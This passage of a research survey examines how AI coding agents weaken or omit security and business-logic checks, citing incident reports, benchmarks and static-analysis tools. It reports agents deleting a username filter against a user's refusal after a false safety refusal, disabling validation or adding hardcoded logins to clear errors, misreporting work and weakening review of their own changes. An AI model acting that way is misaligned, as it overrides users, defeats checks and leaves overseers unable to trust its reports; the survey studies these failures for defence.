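The other report concerns a username moderation filter. According to Al Hasan and Biswas, the filter mistakenly triggered the agent's safety guardrails, which are meant to keep a model from helping with harmful requests. The agent then deleted the filter against the user's wishes. A list of offensive words, which such filters normally need, is a plausible trigger. According to the title of the user's report, the user had chosen to have Claude do nothing and wait for new instructions, but Claude went ahead as if the user had agreed. Without the filter, people could have registered names that the site meant to refuse.

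Deleting the username filter fits the definition of weakening, but the agent wasn't trying to make a feature work. Al Hasan and Biswas classify the case as "false refusal", their category for agents that mistake a legitimate request for a policy violation. None of the four explanations in the previous section covers this motive. The case also casts some doubt on approval prompts as a safeguard, since the user had apparently said no. It is unclear from the published description whether the model ignored that answer or the surrounding software failed to pass it on.

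Both accounts come from annoyed users, who often leave out the exact request they typed. Al Hasan and Biswas also warn that issue trackers over-represent severe failures that users can see. This is a serious limitation here because a user who never reads the agent's edits may not notice a weakened check, and so would not report it.

### Rules that disappear in a rewrite

An agent can also lose a check by leaving it out when it rewrites an old program. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) had Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, rewrite 12 features of a shopping mall management system from Visual Basic 6 into C#. The system has been in use for more than two decades, and Microsoft discontinued Visual Basic 6 in 2008.

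Alves, who maintains the system, first catalogued 160 rules in the old code, including both checks and calculations. The agent then migrated each feature in a single session without human feedback. It could read the old code but not change it. Afterwards, Alves looked for each rule in the new code and ran both versions to compare the data they stored.

The agent reproduced 110 of the 160 rules. It kept 83% of the rules in the simplest features, 85% in the medium-complexity features and 42% in the two most complex ones. An engineer who had not worked on the migration judged the same rules independently, also counted 110 as reproduced, and agreed with Alves on 149 of the 160 verdicts.

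Whether a rule survived depended largely on where the original programmers had put it. The agent usually kept explicit validations in the main logic classes. It tended to drop rules in the code behind input forms, in optional parameters or in settings loaded from the database. In some cases, a rule's location mattered more than the feature's size. The agent kept 67% of the rules in a 926-line feature for managing brands, but 92% in a 4,158-line feature for negotiating proposals.

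Three of the lost rules resemble the checks in the first section:

- **Approval of purchases.** When a mall has switched on approval levels, the old program emails the people who must approve a purchase request, and the request waits until they act. The new program saves every request as "open" and contacts nobody. Alves and colleagues conclude that it creates requests regardless of this approval. Whether a mall would then pay for unapproved goods depends on what the rest of the program does with an open request.
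- **Protected codes.** The old program refuses to delete certain codes for types of consumption, such as water or energy, if they belong to the system's defaults or a setting protects them. The agent left this refusal out, so a user could delete a code that the system relies on.
- **Unique devices.** The old program doesn't allow two mobile devices with the same IMEI, the number that identifies a handset. The agent wrote this check, but neither the code that adds a device nor the code that edits one calls it.

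Of the two reviewers, Alves counted the IMEI check as lost, and the other engineer counted it as preserved. That engineer had a catalogue and was looking for the rule, but still accepted a check that never runs, like the uncalled refund check in the first section.

Whether these losses count as weakening or omission is debatable, but omission describes them better. The agent failed to copy rules that were in the files it had. It didn't delete any checks, and none were preventing it from completing the task. Across rules and database operations, the researchers found 100 divergences from the old program. In 94 of them something was missing, and in the other six the agent had implemented it incorrectly. A mall that switched to the new program would still lose protection it had relied on for years, just as if someone had deleted the checks.

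This case has the best evidence of those here because a catalogue of rules existed before the agent started. But it covers only one system and one agent, with one session per feature. A company planning to use the result would probably test it and have the agent make corrections, which the study's design deliberately excluded.

A second rewrite lost an undocumented rule. In February 2026, the internet company Cloudflare presented vinext, a reimplementation of the widely used website framework Next.js that one engineer had produced with coding agents in a week. The security firm Hacktron found that vinext stored the response to the first logged-in user and served it to everyone who came after, according to Louis Nyffenegger (2026), the founder of the security-training company PentesterLab. Web frameworks save time by keeping copies of responses and serving them to later visitors. Next.js makes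 an exception for requests that carry login information, a practice that grew out of past incidents and appears in no specification. The agents had rebuilt this part from the specification, so they missed the exception. The rule isn't business logic in the narrow sense, because it protects private data on any company's website, but it was lost in the same way as the mall software's hidden rules.

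### Access for anyone with the right identifier

In the next case, the security company Sygnia tested a program that a financial institution had built largely with Claude and used to sign up new customers. The program had plenty of security code. People often leave a sign-up form unfinished and come back before they have an account or a password, so the program needed another way to give them access to their forms.

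Claude's solution was to issue access tokens, which a browser sends with each request to show that it may see a record. The Next Web's *The AI wrote every security control. It skipped the question underneath* reports that the design had tokens that expire, limits on the number of requests, audit logs and detection of suspicious activity. But the server issued a token to anyone who supplied an applicant's GUID, a long identifier that the program assigns to each record, without requiring proof that the person was the applicant.

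A GUID is normally too long to guess, but programs don't protect it like a password, so it may appear in a link or a log file. Anyone who obtained an applicant's GUID could have opened that person's record, including payment details, identity documents and Social Security number, as well as data on any co-applicants. The other protections would have done little to prevent this, because a short-lived token still gives access until it expires and an audit log helps only after someone has opened the record.

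The flaw is a missing permission check, closely related to MITRE's example of a program that fetches any invoice by its number. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Claude removed a requirement for proof from an earlier version. Sygnia found the flaw by having a language model search parts of the code for mistakes in business logic and in decisions about whom to trust.

The Next Web points out that the client is unnamed, that outsiders can't verify the findings, and that Sygnia launched a paid service for testing AI applications on the same day. The mechanism is clear and plausible, but it is harder to judge how much Claude was responsible, because the accounts don't include the developers' instructions. If the developers asked only for temporary tokens for applicants, they left out the same question Claude did.

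Short public descriptions of a flaw often don't show whether a check was removed or never written. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a running list of published vulnerabilities that its makers trace to AI-generated code, links one in a program called MyTube to Claude Code. Someone without an account could become an administrator by registering a passkey, a login method that replaces passwords. The flaw could have come from deleting a check or from never writing one.

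### Moonwell's missing multiplication

Moonwell is a lending service that runs as a set of programs on a blockchain. Borrowers deposit one digital token as security and borrow another. A component called a price oracle supplies each token's dollar price. If a deposit becomes worth too little compared with the loan, anyone may repay part of the loan and take a corresponding part of the deposit at the oracle's price. This is called liquidation, and bots compete to do it.

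One of the tokens is cbETH, which represents ether that its owners have locked up to earn rewards. One cbETH is worth about 1.12 ether, so its price in dollars requires a multiplication:

dollars per cbETH = (ether per cbETH) × (dollars per ether) ≈ 1.12 × 1,960 ≈ 2,200

In February 2026, a contributor to Moonwell submitted a change to how the service obtains prices. According to Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, the new configuration used only the exchange rate between cbETH and ether. As a result, the oracle priced cbETH at about $1.12 instead of roughly $2,200.

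Suppose a borrower had deposited one cbETH and owed $1,000. At the false price, a bot could repay about $1 of the loan and take the token, which was worth $2,200. The borrower would lose the token, and the remaining $999 or so would become bad debt, meaning a loan with no collateral behind it. Other users exploited the error by depositing very little, borrowing cbETH at the false price and keeping it.

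Rekt's anonymously written *Moonwell* describes the sequence of events. GitHub's Copilot reviewed all four changed files and left four comments. Human reviewers approved the change, as did 99.1% of the votes in Moonwell's governance process, and it took effect at 18:01 UTC on 15 February. Within four minutes, the firm that manages Moonwell's risk had noticed the wrong price and cut the borrowing limit for cbETH to almost nothing. But liquidations continued, because correcting the oracle required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days. Liquidators seized 1,096 cbETH, and Moonwell was left with $1.78 million of bad debt. The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026) puts the borrowers' own losses, which are separate from the bad debt, at about $2.68 million net for roughly 181 people.

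Moonwell's loss came from a wrong calculation, and no account describes anyone removing a check. Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy pointed out that neither the tests nor the running system checked for implausible prices. A rule that halts the process when a price differs wildly from the previous one would probably have stopped the change. The edit did test that the price was greater than zero, but the wrong price of 1.12 passed that test.

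### What a co-author line proves

Moonwell became known as an AI failure because the change lists Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary describing Claude as a co-author of the faulty oracle code. Rekt's article also concludes that "the AI made the error", but the price formula isn't among the contributions by Claude that it lists. Those include the test for prices above zero, better handling of a failed call and the removal of an unused import.

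Others put more weight on the people and procedures involved. According to Web3 Is Going Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, the security auditor who had first blamed Claude later softened his criticism and said that senior developers could have made the same mistake, but he still faulted the project for insufficient testing. Wrong prices had already cost Moonwell about $1.7 million in October 2025 and $3.7 million in November, which supports his criticism of the testing.

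A co-author line on a commit (a saved set of code changes) doesn't show who wrote each change, as a dispute from August 2026 illustrates. Wiz (2026), a security company owned by Google, announced that GitHub's Copilot Autofix had written a critical flaw into a public code repository of the data company Snowflake. Its evidence was that the commit containing the flaw listed Copilot as a co-author. The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* (2026) explains that developers often combine all the commits of a proposed change into one, which keeps the co-authors of every part. A reporter from The Hacker News, a security news site, read the original commits and found that Copilot's had changed a different file. GitHub attributes the faulty commit to a Snowflake engineer. Wiz corrected its post the same evening to say that it was unclear whether AI had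 assisted with the change.

In the Moonwell case, the line shows that Claude took part in the change, but nobody has published evidence that Claude wrote or altered the formula. Claude failed to notice the error, as did Copilot, the human reviewers and the voters. The incident shows what a wrong amount can cost when no check catches it, but it is poor evidence about how coding agents treat checks.

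### How the cases compare

None of these agents removed a payment limit, unlike the agent in the refund example. Such removals may be rare, or companies that discover them may fix them without publishing anything. A company that finds excessive refunds would also have to check its code history to learn that an agent had removed a limit.

| Case | Kind of check | Form of change | Strength of evidence |
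|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint for deleting records | Permission | Weakening: the agent deleted a check it had added earlier | First-hand and detailed, but a single run by a security vendor |
| Failing tests | Security logic of an unknown kind | Weakening: the agent commented the logic out | A user's report, which researchers summarise in one line |
| Username filter | Rule on permitted names | Weakening by deletion, though not to make a feature work | A user's report, which researchers summarise in one line |
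| Shopping-mall software | Approvals, protected codes, unique devices | Omission, in a rewrite, of checks the old program had | Strong for these 12 features: a catalogue of rules and two reviewers |
| vinext | Privacy of logged-in users' data | Omission, in a rewrite, of an undocumented rule | Second-hand account of a security firm's finding |
| Customer sign-up application | Permission (proof of identity) | Omission | Vendor's report on an unnamed client |
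| Moonwell | Plausible range for a price | Wrong calculation, plus an omitted check | Strong on the error and the loss, weak on the AI's part in it |

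## How often does it happen?

No published study appears to count how often coding agents weaken business-logic checks. The closest figures come from *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026), a study of web applications built almost entirely by AI agents. It traced 100 of 1,186 vulnerabilities to an agent that had weakened or bypassed a security control to get something working. An agent given nine such tasks again repeated the mistake in 13 of 27 runs. These controls mainly concerned access, so the figures are a poor guide to how often agents weaken limits on amounts.

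Other researchers have counted missing checks in new applications, insecure features in existing code, and violated instructions in real working sessions. Their percentages have different denominators, such as vulnerabilities, tasks or developer complaints, so averaging them wouldn't give a meaningful overall rate.

### New applications

When an agent starts from nothing, there are no checks to weaken at first. Tests of new applications therefore mainly measure omission.

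Tenzai, which has a product for finding vulnerabilities, had five agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin) each build the same three applications from identical prompts. It found 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 applications, according to SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested*. None was an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw, but four of the five agents built a shop that accepted orders for negative quantities, and three allowed negative prices. If such a shop multiplies price by quantity, an order for minus two items at 50 euros comes to minus 100 euros, and the shop may owe the customer money.

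The prompts didn't say that orders had to be positive. It is fair to hold the agents to that rule because most developers would assume it, but it is about the most obvious rule a shop can have, unlike a limit that one company chose for itself. The "four of five" figure is also based on only one shop per agent.

DryRun Security, which sells a code-review tool, ran a similar test with Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Each agent built a racing game and a web application for tracking children's allergies, submitting each feature as a pull request, which is a set of changes proposed for review before it is added to the program. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports that DryRun's tool found 143 issues, with at least one in 26 of the 30 pull requests. All three versions of the game accepted scores, balances and unlocked items from the player's side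 without checking them on the server, so a player could have sent any balance. Every program also contained code to limit how often a user can send requests, but, as with the uncalled refund check in the first section, no agent had connected it to the application.

The total of 143 overstates how many issues remained at the end. Scans of the six finished programs listed 53 issues, and the allergy application already had nine before the agents began. DryRun used its own tool for all the scans, so the counts also depend on how many false alarms the tool raises.

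Agents enforce stated rules much more often than unstated ones. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, had each agent build the same application six times, three times with each of two web frameworks (toolkits that supply the common parts of a web application). They then ran 33 scripted attacks on the finished code, 25 of which tested stated requirements, such as keeping ordinary users out of the administrators' pages. The agents passed 92% to 96% of these tests with FastAPI and 73% to 75% with Next.js. The other eight attacks tested protections that the prompts hadn't mentioned, and both agents passed only about 40% of them. None of the 12 applications limited repeated login attempts.

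About half of the gap between the frameworks came from six tests in which FastAPI supplies the protection automatically. The rest came from weaker code that agents wrote when they had to supply the protection themselves. With Next.js, even the stated rule about administrators' pages held in only some runs. No framework comes with a company's refund limit, so agents always have to write the code that enforces business rules themselves.

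Ong and Vikati gave their six prompts one after another but attacked only the finished applications. A failed test could therefore mean that the agent never wrote the check, or that it wrote the check for an early prompt and removed it for a later one, as in Contrast Security's case.

The study by Deng and colleagues is much larger and covers applications that people put online. They collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI had written at least 90% of both the saved changes and the lines of code, using Claude Code or the app-building platform Lovable. They then randomly picked 200 of those that had a working public website. AI auditors produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws. The researchers merged duplicates and discarded reports that didn't hold up, and then two of them independently confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities.

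Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one vulnerability. The largest category was broken access control, with 339 vulnerabilities in 64% of the applications. More than half of all the vulnerabilities (658) came from omitting what Deng and colleagues call hidden security rules, which are requirements that safe software must meet but the user hadn't mentioned. Their examples, such as validating input and storing passwords only in scrambled form, would apply at any company.

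### Controls that agents weakened to clear an error

Deng and colleagues also read the history of each vulnerable piece of code to distinguish checks that were never written from checks that had been weakened. They attribute 100 vulnerabilities, or 8.4%, to "function-fix side effects", in which an agent resolved a visible error by relaxing or bypassing a security control. In one application, logins were failing with an error from the authentication service. The agent added a second login route with a fixed username and password in the code, so anyone who knew them could log in. The researchers rated 77 of the 100 as high or critical severity.

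The true number of weakenings is probably somewhat higher. New routes around an existing check also count as weakening, but Deng and colleagues put them in another category, which has 110 vulnerabilities. That category also includes cases where an agent adds a protection to new code but forgets the old code, which isn't weakening. They don't report how many of each there were, so weakening accounts for between 8.4% and 17.7% of the vulnerabilities. Even the lower figure amounts to one weakened control for every two applications, though some applications may have had several and others none.

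The researchers replayed 70 of the original tasks to estimate how likely an agent is to weaken a control that blocks its task, which a share of vulnerabilities can't show. They restored the code to its state before the mistake, requested the same functionality without mentioning the danger, and checked by hand whether the same or a similar vulnerability came back. They ran each task three times in each of eight setups. The baseline setup gave GPT-5.6 Terra a short request in the style of a non-expert, and each of the others changed one thing from that baseline.

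| Setup | Tasks where an agent had weakened a control (27 runs) | All tasks (210 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.1% | 25.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 40.7% | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 37.0% | 26.2% |
| Request to review its own changes | 40.7% | 23.8% |
| Request for well-structured code | 33.3% | 22.9% |
| Request for code "ready for production" | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| Added security guidance for the agent | 25.9% | 11.9% |
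| Detailed request with technical instructions | 55.6% | 45.7% |

Weakened controls had the highest baseline repeat rate of the seven types of mistake tested. In about a fifth of all runs that reproduced a vulnerability, the agent acknowledged the risk but still delivered the insecure code.

This is the best available evidence, but it comes from nine tasks. If the 27 baseline runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 31% to 66%. Because they repeat the same nine tasks, the real uncertainty is greater, and the drop from 13 runs to seven with security guidance could be chance. Deng and colleagues also chose tasks on which an agent had already made the mistake once, so 48.1% is the rate of repeating a known mistake. The rate on a randomly chosen ticket is almost certainly lower.

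### New features in existing code

Companies more often ask agents to extend a program they already have. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from open-source projects. For each task, they found a feature that a human programmer wrote insecurely and someone later repaired. They went back to the version before the repair, removed the feature, and asked an agent to write it from a description that didn't mention security. One set of tests then checked whether the feature worked, and another checked whether it was secure.

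Of the 12 combinations of model and framework, Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent produced the most working features. It got 57.0% of the features to work, but only 11.8% of all features were both working and secure, so about four out of five working features had a vulnerability. Across the 12 combinations, the share of features that were both working and secure ranged from 3.8% to 12.9%. The newest model in these results, Gemini 3 Pro, dates from November 2025, so the scores may not hold for the agents companies use now.

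When Zhao and colleagues told the agent which type of weakness to avoid, the share of features that were both working and secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and the share that worked, secure or not, fell slightly.

SusVibes measures omitted checks rather than removed ones, because the agent writes each feature from scratch. The tasks are also unusually easy to get wrong, since a human programmer got each one wrong the first time. Many have little to do with business rules. In one, the agent wrote a password check that gave correct answers but responded faster for some accounts, which could help an attacker learn which usernames exist.

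*SecProbe* (2026), an evaluation of agents on security vulnerabilities, contains cases closer to business logic. In one, a program was supposed to serve certain files only to registered callers. The repaired code confined requests to the permitted folder but still gave a public guest a file from it. In another, the repair restricted the kind of data the program would load but didn't check that the values were within policy. Both repairs left out a check rather than weakening an existing one, and individual cases like these don't show how often the problem occurs.

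### Real working sessions

Benchmarks use tasks that researchers choose. For ordinary work, the largest source is *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which analysed logs of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. A language model searched the logs for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded nearly half of the candidates for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two human reviewers judged 93% of a random sample of these to be genuine.

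The most common problem, found in 38.3% of the episodes, was the agent violating an explicit constraint from the developer. That comes to about 6,200 violations, or three for every ten sessions, although some sessions had several. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell, but the share with a violated constraint grew.

Most of the examples Tang and colleagues give are instructions about how to work, which have little to do with business rules. Agents asked for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, or turned a small database change into a full migration. More importantly, the method can detect only what developers noticed and complained about. If the developer in the refund example had seen the tests pass and accepted the agent's fix, the session would have counted as free of problems. The data also suggest that an agent's report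 might mislead the developer. In 27.6% of the episodes where an agent misreported its work, it had also violated a constraint, typically while reporting that it had met the developer's condition.

Another analysis used a language model to judge the full records of 8,600 real sessions, rather than relying on complaints. In about 2% of sessions, the model found severe cases of an agent weakening the review or monitoring of its work without permission. An agent might merge code that nobody had approved, for example. These cases involve checks on the agent rather than checks in the product, such as a refund limit. The behaviour is similar enough for the figure to be of interest, but there is no reason to expect agents to weaken product checks at the same rate.

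A third kind of record comes from Al Hasan and Biswas, who confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 bug reports. Many had more than one label. The most common label, given to 221 failures, was again the violation of a user's constraint or instruction. The label "authorization bypass", given to 100, covers agents that exceeded their own permissions, such as by editing files outside their assigned folder. It does not refer to removing permission checks.

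The relevant category, "evasive repair", covers 13 cases (2.4% of the total) in which an agent hides a failure instead of fixing the bug behind it. The example is the report of commented-out security logic from the previous section, which the researchers describe here as validation logic that the agent disabled to get rid of a type error. Al Hasan and Biswas point out that such data can't give a failure rate per task, because issue trackers contain failures but not successful sessions.

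### Reasons to expect a low rate, and reasons the counts may be too low

Agents can remove business-logic checks only if they work on business logic, and some evidence suggests that they did so less than other kinds of work. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied how much AI-generated code real projects contain and how much harm it does. They trained a detector to tell AI-generated code from human code, and applied it to changes from 2022 to 2025 in the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories and to more than 7,000 changes linked to entries in CVE, a public register of known vulnerabilities in particular products. AI-generated code was mostly tests, documentation, refactoring, and code that connects other components. Humans still wrote most of the core logic and security-critical configuration, and often acted as gatekeepers for AI's changes.

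If that pattern holds inside companies, agents rarely get the chance to weaken a refund limit. But it describes popular open-source projects up to 2025, and in the applications that Deng and colleagues studied, agents wrote nearly everything. The detector may also have partly learned to tell old code from new rather than human code from AI code, because its examples of human code date from 2008 to 2010 and its examples of AI code are recent.

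Counts based on known vulnerabilities also tend to miss flaws in business rules. If the shop in the refund example discovered the 5,000-dollar payout and fixed its code without disclosing the flaw, there would be no CVE entry. Even if somebody published the flaw, it would have no obvious category in the statistics, because MITRE's business-logic entries don't cover wrong sums of money. A classifier might file it under input validation, where it would look like any other missing check on user input.

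Auditors who read the code directly have a related problem. Deng and colleagues confirmed flaws by inspecting each application's code and trying the attack on its website. This method can confirm that anyone can bypass a login, but it can't confirm that a discount is larger than the owner intended if the owner never wrote down the intended limit. The 1,186 confirmed vulnerabilities therefore probably underrepresent violations of rules specific to one company. The size of the undercount is unknown, and it could be small if agents mostly leave such rules alone.

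### How to measure it directly

Researchers could measure this directly by planting a check that blocks a requested feature and counting how often agents remove or loosen it. The refund ticket could serve as a template. Researchers would take a working program with written rules and put a fault into one of its checks, such as the missing currency conversion, so that the check refuses a legitimate request. An agent would get a ticket and a visible test for that request. For every ticket, it would be possible to pass all the tests without weakening the check.

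After the agent finishes, the researchers would send the program a hidden set of requests that the rules forbid and the original program refused. Let *n* be the number of runs, *f* the number that pass the visible tests and still refuse every forbidden request, and *w* the number that pass the visible tests but allow at least one. Two rates are then of interest:

- *w*/*n*, the share of all runs that end in a weakened check behind a working feature;
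- *w*/(*w* + *f*), the same share among runs that look successful.

With 60 correct fixes, 10 weakened checks and 30 failed attempts, weakened checks make up 10% of all attempts and about 14% of those that pass the tests. The second rate is the risk for a developer who accepts whatever passes the tests.

The hidden requests need careful design, because one check can hide the fact that another is missing or faulty. In one *SecProbe* case, the agent left a fault in the check that should have refused reused one-time codes, but a conflict over version numbers masked the problem. *SecProbe* deals with this by using requests that satisfy all the surrounding checks and varying only the condition under test. For example, a request for a forbidden refund of 5,000 dollars should come from a logged-in customer with a real order and no earlier refund. Researchers should also look at the payment records,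 since a program can return an error message and still pay out.

A control group would get tickets for features that the planted check doesn't block. Agents may sometimes lose a check by accident, as in the shopping-mall rewrite, so comparing the groups would show how much more often they lose one when it blocks the feature. Human developers should work on some of the same tickets to show whether agents are worse than people. It would also help to vary the kind of check, how hard the real fault is to find, and whether a visible test already covers a forbidden request.

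Measuring a rarer behaviour takes more runs. If 100 independent runs produce no weakened check, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. It takes about 1,100 runs per group to reliably distinguish a 2% rate from a 4% rate. These runs should cover many different tickets, because repeated runs of one ticket tend to resemble each other.

A company could make a rougher measurement on its own code. It would collect past changes by coding agents to files that contain checks, send the same forbidden requests to the code before and after each change, and list every request that only the older version refused. Someone who knows the company's rules would then have to exclude the cases where removing the check was legitimate.

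## Why do static analyzers miss it?

A static analyzer looks for defects in source code without running it. Most of its rules describe code that is dangerous in any program, and a refund function whose limit was removed contains no such code. Newer tools use language models to infer the rules a program is probably meant to follow, and they find many missing permission checks that ordinary analyzers overlook. But they can't infer a limit the company chose for itself if the deleted check was the only record of it. Comparing the program with its earlier version avoids this problem but produces many false alarms.

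### Pattern rules and data-flow analysis

The simplest analyzers search for patterns, and each rule checks only the form of the code in one place. In Bandit, a free analyzer for Python, rule B602 flags commands that the program runs through the operating system's shell, and rule B105 flags text that looks like a password written into the code.

Data-flow analysis follows values from one part of a program to another. Security tools mostly use a form called taint analysis. For each language and its libraries, a tool's developers list the functions that read outside input (sources), the operations that hostile input can subvert (sinks), and the functions that make input safe (sanitizers). The analyzer marks every value that comes from a source, along with every value computed from it. It removes the mark when the value passes through a sanitizer, and reports a flaw if a marked value reaches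 a sink.

SQL injection fits this scheme well. Text a user types into a search box comes from a source, and the database command is a sink. The same lists of sources and sinks work for every program in the language.

### Both methods on the refund example

This is the agent's version of the refund function again:

```python
def refund(order, amount, currency):
    if currency == order.currency and amount > order.paid:
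        raise RefundRefused("more than the customer paid")
    pay_out(order.customer, amount, currency)
```

A pattern search finds two comparisons, an error and a function call, but no shell command, password or unsafe library. The types are also correct, since the function compares numbers with numbers and currency codes with currency codes.

Taint analysis marks `amount` and `currency` because both come from the customer's request, and follows them into `pay_out`. The company wrote that function itself, so it isn't on the analyzer's list of sinks. If `pay_out` stores the amount in a database, the analyzer checks whether the amount could alter the database command. It couldn't if the programmer used the recommended method, so the analyzer reports nothing in that case.

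If the shop adds `pay_out` to the list of sinks, the analyzer reports the agent's version, but also the original code and the right fix, because the requested amount reaches the payout in all three. The comparison only decides whether the next line runs and doesn't change the amount. *RoleCast* (Son, McKinley and Shmatikov, 2011) illustrates this with a program that deletes the table of all users if the requester is an administrator. The database command is fixed text with no user input, so taint analysis finds no flaw even if the administrator check is missing.

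A static analyzer could catch the agent's edit, but somebody at the shop would have to write a rule for it. The rule would require every path to `pay_out` to first compare the converted amount with `order.paid`. Analyzers can trace paths, so they could detect that the path for foreign currencies skips this comparison.

### Three obstacles

One obstacle is that the defect is a missing check, which could have been in many places, whereas an injection flaw is on a particular line. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) discusses a program that fetches an invoice by its number. An analyzer can easily find that line, but it is a flaw only if nothing elsewhere has already restricted users to their own invoices. The applications in the paper's benchmark have a median of 220 routes (the addresses and methods through which a program accepts requests). A simple rule has to report every lookup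 by number or none of them.

The rule may also be known only within the organisation, so the same refund code can be a defect in one shop and correct in another. Even common permission rules have no standard form in code. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to protect a record, including comparing its owner with the user, restricting the database query to the user's own records, and calling a permission function that may be several files away.

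Finally, most analyzers check only the current code, not what a change removed. The agent's refund function could have been written for a shop that exempts foreign currencies, and only the older version shows that this shop didn't. Some teams have their analyzer report only findings that are new since the last version, but this doesn't help if the analyzer finds nothing in either version.

Because of these obstacles, two widely used analyzers, CodeQL and Semgrep, did poorly in tests on real access-control flaws. Yang and colleagues collected 69 pairs of code samples, each showing an endpoint before and after its developers fixed such a flaw. CodeQL flagged none of the vulnerable versions it ran on, and none of its rules for the languages involved covered the ownership of records. Semgrep flagged 17.1% of the vulnerable versions and 16.2% of the fixed ones, so its warnings had almost nothing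 to do with the flaws. When Duarte and colleagues ran Semgrep on 30 published access-control flaws, it produced 6,398 findings. Only 66 pointed to the right files or routes, and none described the actual flaw.

Both studies cover missing or wrong permission checks, but they don't separate checks that were never written from checks that were weakened. An analyzer that reads only the current version of the code can't tell these apart either. DryRun, a code-review company, makes a similar complaint about pattern-based scanners, according to Help Net Security. It says they don't trace whether a program uses its checks, though DryRun sells an alternative.

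### Inferring the rules from the rest of the program

If nobody has written the rules down, a tool may be able to work them out from the program. *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001) showed how to find errors without knowing the correct behaviour in advance. One of its methods looks for contradictions in the code. A Linux driver, for example, checked whether a pointer was null and then dereferenced it in the branch where it was null, so either the check or the dereference had to be wrong.

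Their other method infers rules from what the code does in most cases. If a program follows one function call with a certain other call in 999 of 1,000 cases, the remaining case is probably an error. If the two calls occur together only once, the pairing is probably a coincidence. These methods found hundreds of errors in Linux and OpenBSD.

Nine years later, Felmetsger, Cavedon and colleagues applied the idea to business logic in *Toward Automated Detection of Logic Vulnerabilities in Web Applications*. Their tool, Waler, records a web application during normal use and derives statements that held every time, such as that a user is an administrator whenever a certain function runs, or that an order's total equals the total of its shopping cart. Waler then searches the code for paths on which a statement could be false. Many of the statements happened to be true only in the recorded sessions,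 so Waler generally keeps one only if a check enforces it on at least one path in the program.

RoleCast, a tool by Son and colleagues, looks for database changes made without a permission check. It groups a program's files by the kind of user they serve, because an administrator's page needs different checks from a customer's. Within each group, it looks for conditions that end the request when they fail, and reports database changes that lack the condition most others have. In 11 applications, it found 13 previously unreported vulnerabilities and raised three false alarms.

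These tools were built to find omissions. They can also detect a removed check, provided that enough similar checks remain.

### Rules enforced in only one place

If 40 functions in the shop's program pay out money and 39 of them compare the amount with a limit, a static analyzer that looks for deviations from the majority can flag the other one. The refund example has only one function that pays out money, so the analyzer has no majority to compare it with, either before or after an agent deletes the limit check.

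Good design makes this situation common. Programmers usually put a rule in one shared function so that they only have to change it once. If 40 features all call `check_refund_limit` and an agent loosens the comparison inside it, all 40 still apply the same check.

RoleCast reports a potential vulnerability whenever a group contains a single case, because it has nothing to compare the case with. The warning would appear both before and after the agent's edit. FLINT, the tool by Yang and colleagues, also compares related endpoints, but only if at least two of them have a stricter check, so it wouldn't help with a single refund function. It did help with a plugin for the messaging program Mattermost, where the code checked ownership when deleting or editing a comment but not when restoring a deleted one.

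Waler has a related weakness because it treats a surviving check as evidence that the programmer intended a rule, so deleting the only check removes that evidence. The agent's currency exception would in principle be easier to detect, because refunds in euros on a euro order still go through the comparison while refunds in dollars skip it, and Waler looks for this kind of difference between paths. But Waler would first have to learn the limit from sessions that included no legitimate dollar refund that seemed to exceed it, such as 110 dollars on a 100-euro order.

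In *Finding Security Bugs in Web Applications*, Near and Jackson compare each application with a catalogue of common access-control patterns instead of relying on what most of the code does. This method can find a single unprotected record, but the catalogue won't include a rule specific to one shop, such as its refund limit.

### Combining language models with static analysis

Language models are trained on a great deal of other software, so they can draw on more than what most of the program's own code does. They may identify an invoice as normally private even if no other code in the program protects it.

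ABSENTIA, the tool by Duarte and colleagues, uses this knowledge systematically. Its agents first map the application's routes. For each route, an agent lists the properties the code should guarantee, such as "only the account that owns an invoice can read it", and looks for the code that enforces each one. It then tries to describe a request that would violate the property. ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 flaws, while CodeQL and Semgrep found none. In two of the 19 cases, it also reported the flaw in the repaired version. Another model checked ABSENTIA's findings overall and confirmed 51% of them.

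FLINT relies less on the language model. The model lists the records that an endpoint touches and the checks that seem to protect them, and a conventional program analysis then verifies each check. Yang and colleagues illustrate the reason for this with a business-intelligence platform that let users delete access tokens. The code checked whether the user was allowed to delete the token, but it set the user as the token's owner without looking up the real owner, so the check always passed. A language model that reviewed this code found no flaw, and cited the useless check when asked whether anything restricted the deletion. FLINT traced where the values in the check came from and rejected the check.

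FLINT flagged 85.2% of the vulnerable versions in the 69 pairs, while the same language model, given the same code but no verification, flagged 46.7%. But FLINT also flagged 27.2% of the repaired versions. Claude Code, running on that model with access to the whole code base, flagged 91.9% of the vulnerable versions and 12.3% of the repaired ones. Verification therefore isn't clearly better than letting a coding agent read more of the program.

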